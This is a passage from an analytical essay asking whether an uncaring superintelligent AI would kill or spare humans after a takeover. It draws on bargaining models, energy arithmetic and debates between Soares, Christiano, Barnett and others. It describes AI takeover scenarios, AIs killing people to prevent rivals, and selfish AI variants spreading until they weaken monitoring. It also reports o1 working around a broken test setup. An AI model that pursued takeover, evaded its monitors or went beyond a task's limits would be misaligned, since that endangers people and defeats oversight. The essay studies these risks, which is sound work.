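No real process could reach the last row, and the middle row is optimistic. But s also depends on how many people have to survive. With today's farming, 0.0015 of the land would feed about 36 million people, which is enough for humanity to survive but less than 1% of the people now alive.

Land is also easier to divide than other things people need. Both sides would share one atmosphere, and the AI could heat it by 28°C if it used fusion power very heavily. People would then gain little from keeping their fields.

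An AI could also have a goal that only complete success would satisfy, such as leaving no living thing on Earth. Then 99% of the land would be worth nothing to it, and it would do better to fight than to share whenever p was greater than c_A, even if it was quite weak. Few of the goals that people discuss are like this. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can prove about 99% as many with 99% of the land. If it won't leave people the last 1%, that is because it would lose little by fighting for it. The power gap and the goal together rule out a deal in such a case, and the same AI might have shared the land when it was weaker.

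### Deals that nobody survives

Fearon's result holds even when s is too large. As long as both sides would lose something by fighting, they would both prefer some agreement to a war, but that agreement might not keep anyone alive. The researcher Steven Byrnes made this point in a comment on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a 2024 post by Matthew Barnett. He argued that as people have less to offer and less power to do harm, the "negotiated solution" gets worse for them, until the AIs offer to let people die painlessly if they don't resist.

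People who were certain to lose might accept. People with a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving a fight would have to weigh that chance against a worse death if they lost, and many would probably fight. Weak states have tended to resist when giving in threatened their survival, and people facing starvation would have even less reason to surrender. So the second argument is fairly convincing about what humans would do, provided they knew what was happening and still had some means of fighting.

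### A fight for one side and land clearance for the other

The AI, by contrast, might need only the sunlight that falls on a valley. Its work there would be finished once the solar panels were up, and if the farmers moved somewhere it had no use for, it would have no reason to follow them. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

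This undermines the fourth step of the second argument, that each side can get what it needs only by destroying the other. The AI needs people out of the way, or has no need to keep them alive. Humans, however, might need to destroy the AI, because a truce with something that keeps growing stronger may not last. Only the humans could then be fighting a war to the death, as in Butler's letter, while the AI treated their attacks as a hazard of construction.

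The two positions are more alike when the AI has a real chance of losing. If people would switch off every copy of the AI after winning, an AI with a 60% chance of victory would have as much at stake as they did, and the fight would be to the death for both. The danger becomes more one-sided as the power gap widens, and an AI with a 99.9% chance of victory would face little of it.

### Why an AI might target people

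An AI could have a reason to attack people even if it had no use for their land, because they might build a rival to it. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would be easier for the AI than making its infrastructure safe from any future rival or monitoring people who were trying to evade the monitoring.

This motive makes people the target, so it fits the idea of a war better than the need for sunlight does. But an AI could also prevent a rival by seizing the chip factories and data centres and leaving everyone alive, because nobody can train a superintelligence without large numbers of advanced chips. One reader of Soares's post argued that even assigning several superintelligent guards to each human would take little energy compared with what the humans consume.

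The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar objection in the same discussion. He estimated that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. He found it more plausible that a weak AI would kill people to win a conflict. An AI that controlled only a few data centres might be unable to guard every chip factory, and causing a pandemic might look easier.

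The rival-AI motive is therefore strongest when people can still do something about their situation. This makes it hard to combine with the anthill argument, which assumes that they can't.

### Mohseni's model

Mohseni, in the paper on mutualism between humans and AI, asks whether people could stay at least as well off as they were before AI. People could fail that test without dying, but the model also helps to show what would keep them alive. It has five main parts:

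1. Humans get a share x of all resources, and the AI gets 1 − x.
2. Human well-being is 1 − e^(−gx), where g is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and g was 1, so their well-being was about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. Mohseni calls this share x_h.
3. The AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. If humans get too little to keep supplying labour and infrastructure, its output falls to a fraction θ of that. An AI with θ = 0 needs people completely, and one with θ = 1 doesn't need them at all.
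4. If the two sides fail to agree, each gets its *disagreement point*, meaning what it ends up with if there is no deal. For humans this is their earlier well-being minus whatever conflict or competition costs them. The AI loses a fraction γ of the most it could produce.
5. The AI gives human well-being a weight α and its own output a weight 1 − α. The number α is its degree of alignment, and α = 0 means that it doesn't care about people at all.

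The two sides then settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power.

Mohseni first considers an AI that doesn't care about people. It will leave them as well off as before only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

For a deal to leave people no worse off than before, the AI's dependence on them, 1 − θ, plus the damage they could do, γ, must be greater than the share of resources they need. This has the same form as the survival condition, with dependence in place of humans' chance of winning a war. Suppose people need a tenth of all resources and could destroy a twentieth of the AI's output. If θ is 0.8, the sum of dependence and damage is 0.25, and such a deal is possible. If θ is 0.97, the sum is 0.08, which is less than the tenth they need, so people must end up worse off.

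Capability, κ, doesn't appear in the condition, because a more capable AI gains more from working with people but also does better without them. Capability still matters indirectly. If people can destroy five power stations, an AI with 100 could lose a twentieth of its output, but an AI with a million could lose almost none.

To ask about survival, we can replace x_h with s. If s is 0.004, an AI that people couldn't harm would have to depend on them for at least 0.4% of its output. Most people could become economically useless to the AI before that condition failed.

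Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee people a good deal. An AI with enough bargaining power would pay them only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have without an agreement, whichever was more. Competition between AIs could raise the payment, though never above 1 − θ, and competition between people would lower it. If any of several countries could supply the chips an AI needed, for example, each would undercut the others. Only a group that controlled something irreplaceable would be in a strong position, and everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

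Once the AI neither needs people nor fears them, only its care for them can keep them as well off as before. For that care to be enough, α must be greater than κx_h ÷ (κx_h + 0.63). The table applies this condition to the case where people need a tenth of all resources.

| AI's capability, κ | Least weight it must give to human well-being, α |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

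A very capable AI would have to care about almost nothing but human well-being, because the more capable it became, the more output it would give up by leaving a field to people. Mohseni acknowledges that the exact values depend on the units used to measure output and well-being. The upward trend depends on the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable, so extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans. If technology made people more productive at the same pace as the AI (g equal to κ), the required α would stay at about 0.73, even for an AI with all the bargaining power.

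Alignment also has to last. Mohseni supposes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, which gives a selfish variant an advantage over one that leaves a tenth of its resources to humans. If monitors confiscate half the resources of each selfish variant they catch, they must catch at least a fifth of the selfish variants to stop their spread. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, selfish variants can become common enough to weaken the monitoring, and then they take over.

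Mohseni assumes without proof that more capable AIs will depend less on people and lose relatively less in a conflict. People might keep finding new tasks that AIs need them to do, in which case θ would never reach 1.

### Trade

People might hope that AIs would keep trading with humans even after becoming better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the economics with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both foods faster, and working alone it needs 26 hours while Sylvania needs 50. Trade still saves both countries time. If Freedonia bakes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it finishes in 25 hours and Sylvania in 45.

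The calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will survive. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but if Freedonia could save two by taking Sylvania's land, without effort or loss, it would do better to take it. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs alongside a superior AI, makes an exception for this case. If energy can be turned into more computing power, starving people to build more AI could be advantageous.

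American horses and mules could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but their numbers fell by more than half. Trade can therefore keep people alive only while their work is worth more to the AI than the sunlight and land they use.

### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI that wanted only a fixed amount of electricity would have no reason to take over all the land. Mohseni accepts that people might lose little by living alongside such an AI. But people may also want to be able to correct an AI, and one with a limited goal could still resist correction. Mohseni finds that if people value that control highly enough, even an AI with a limited goal would need to care about them to some extent.

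Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at modest AIs. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Training an AI to solve hard problems also tends to make it persistent. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a computer program, but the program failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test system's set-up, started the program itself and got the answer that way.

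That is good evidence of persistence within a task, but weaker evidence of a goal without limits. A chess program may contest every pawn, but a second board would be of no use to it. Some game-playing programs even take longer than necessary to finish games they are sure to win, because their training rewarded only the win.

Yudkowsky gives other reasons to expect limitless expansion. A lazy AI might find it easiest to build a servant that wasn't lazy. An AI with many goals would have a reason to keep expanding if more energy would always help it achieve at least one of them a little better. And if a hundred AIs were content with what they had and one kept expanding, people would be safe only if the others stopped it.

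### The price of a little sunlight

Perhaps even an insatiable AI would leave the Earth alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky worked out how little the Earth's sunlight would be worth to an AI with a Dyson shell. The Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometres, and by the time the Sun's light gets here, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres. The Earth's share is

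(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send you $77. If Arnault gave away $77 at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more possible gifts than that.

Yudkowsky's comparison is a little unfair to people who hope that an AI would spare them. They are asking only to keep the sunlight they already have, and a billionaire who wouldn't give a stranger $77 might well pay it to avoid killing one. Yudkowsky would reply that this billionaire cares about the stranger, and an indifferent AI wouldn't. He intended the comparison only to refute the claim that the size of the solar system makes an uncaring AI safe, and it does.

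To keep the Earth habitable, the AI would also have to do somewhat more than give up some sunlight. Collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth would give off their waste heat as infrared. If they did so evenly in all directions, the Earth would get about as much energy from them as it now gets from the Sun. If the AI also left a gap for sunlight, the Earth would get twice as much, enough to raise its average temperature to about 60°C by the simple radiation formula that Freitas used. The AI would therefore have to direct its waste heat elsewhere, which would still be a small task for an AI that could surround a star with collectors.

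But an AI can be generous while giving up so little only after it has built a Dyson shell. The table shows what it would give up at earlier stages by putting no solar panels on land.

| What the AI could collect | Share it gives up by sparing the Earth |
|---|---|
| Only the sunlight on the Earth's land | 100% |
| The same amount again in space | 50% |
| Ten times as much in space | 9% |
| Nearly all the Sun's light | 0.000000045% |

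An AI confined to the Earth would have to give up nearly everything to spare the whole planet, although it could leave people enough to survive on by giving up much less. The order in which it expanded could therefore decide whether people lived. If it first covered the farmland to generate power for reaching space, people would starve while sparing them still required a large sacrifice, even though a few decades later the AI could have spared the whole planet by giving up almost nothing.

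An AI could instead start with the deserts. Solar panels on a tenth of Earth's land would supply 25 times as much energy as humanity uses today, which should be enough to begin building in space. Expanding this way might take longer, but Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

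A month's delay is negligible only if the AI is patient. An AI that valued every year equally would lose about one part in 120 billion of a ten-billion-year future by waiting a month. One that valued each year 5% less than the one before would lose about 0.4% of everything it cared about, roughly ten million times what it would lose by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

### Caring a little

Christiano's main reply to Soares was that an AI that would lose so little by sparing people might do so even if it cared about them only slightly. He estimated that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on many things, including the good treatment of fictional characters. Christiano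 thought that preferences develop in messy ways, and that nobody had good reason to be confident that an AI would have none about the civilisation that built it.

Soares replied that the post was about a completely indifferent AI, and that whether a real AI would care a little was a separate question. He thought that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it grew more capable, would be nearly as hard as aligning it fully. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care a bit about something *like* humans. But people who protect nature often reshape it to suit their own taste, and an AI might likewise replace people with an improved copy. A later post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, described the dispute as feeling "unresolved".

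Neither Christiano nor Soares had a superintelligence to examine. Christiano relied partly on the example of humans. Soares pointed to two general ideas: that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and that a goal slightly different from human values could leave out nearly everything people care about. One species is weak evidence about machines, but we also can't tell which goals training will produce just from knowing that almost any goal is possible.

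Redwood Research estimates an 85% chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because others might reward it. It puts the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at 20%, which leaves people about a 70% chance of being spared in this way. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively wanted to kill people, it estimates that about half of all people would die, with about a 25% chance of extinction. These are rough guesses, and one reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

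An AI's slight concern for humans could come to nothing if the AI was impatient or never acted on something so minor. Plenty of builders would rather not kill ants, but hardly any hire someone to move the nest, because the trouble outweighs their slight wish to spare the ants.

A small motive to spare humans could also fail if several AIs were competing. Going a few days faster would gain almost nothing for a single AI in control of everything, but it could decide a war between two. An AI that slowed down to protect farmland might lose to one that didn't. Christiano thought this was the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. This would be a real war, because the AIs could hurt each other, but humans would be bystanders killed by it. Soares expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so that any such conflict would be short.

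### Whether a useless humanity would be safer

Barnett argues that people might become safer as they mattered less. Once AIs did most of the work and held most of the power, they could kill people more easily but would have less reason to, because people could no longer obstruct them. Similarly, hunter-gatherers today rarely obstruct anyone's plans in a modern city, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

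Barnett anticipates the objection that people kill wild animals by clearing forests, even when they don't see the animals as a threat. He gives three reasons why AIs might treat humans better than that. Unlike animals, humans can negotiate and keep agreements. AIs might also adopt rules that protect weaker minds, since each of them could one day be weaker than a newer model. Finally, humans might enhance themselves, perhaps by moving their minds onto computers, and so remain part of the AIs' society.

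The rule protecting weaker minds is the most interesting of these, because it could appeal to an AI that cared only about itself. But the rule would have to cover humans as well as older AIs, and the strongest AI would have to expect to be overtaken, which it wouldn't if it could prevent anyone from building a successor. Negotiating helps people only if they have something to offer or threaten, as Byrnes's example of the painless death shows.

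Mohseni partly agrees with Barnett. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people lose nothing when it stops needing them. But an AI could still leave people worse off without a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

Barnett's argument therefore works well against the rival-AI motive, which disappears once people can't build a rival. It is much weaker against the need for sunlight, because a field is just as useful to an AI whether or not its owner is dangerous. Hunter-gatherers lost most of the land that farmers could use, and many of those who kept their way of life into modern times lived in deserts, dense forests and the Arctic, where few farmers wanted to settle.
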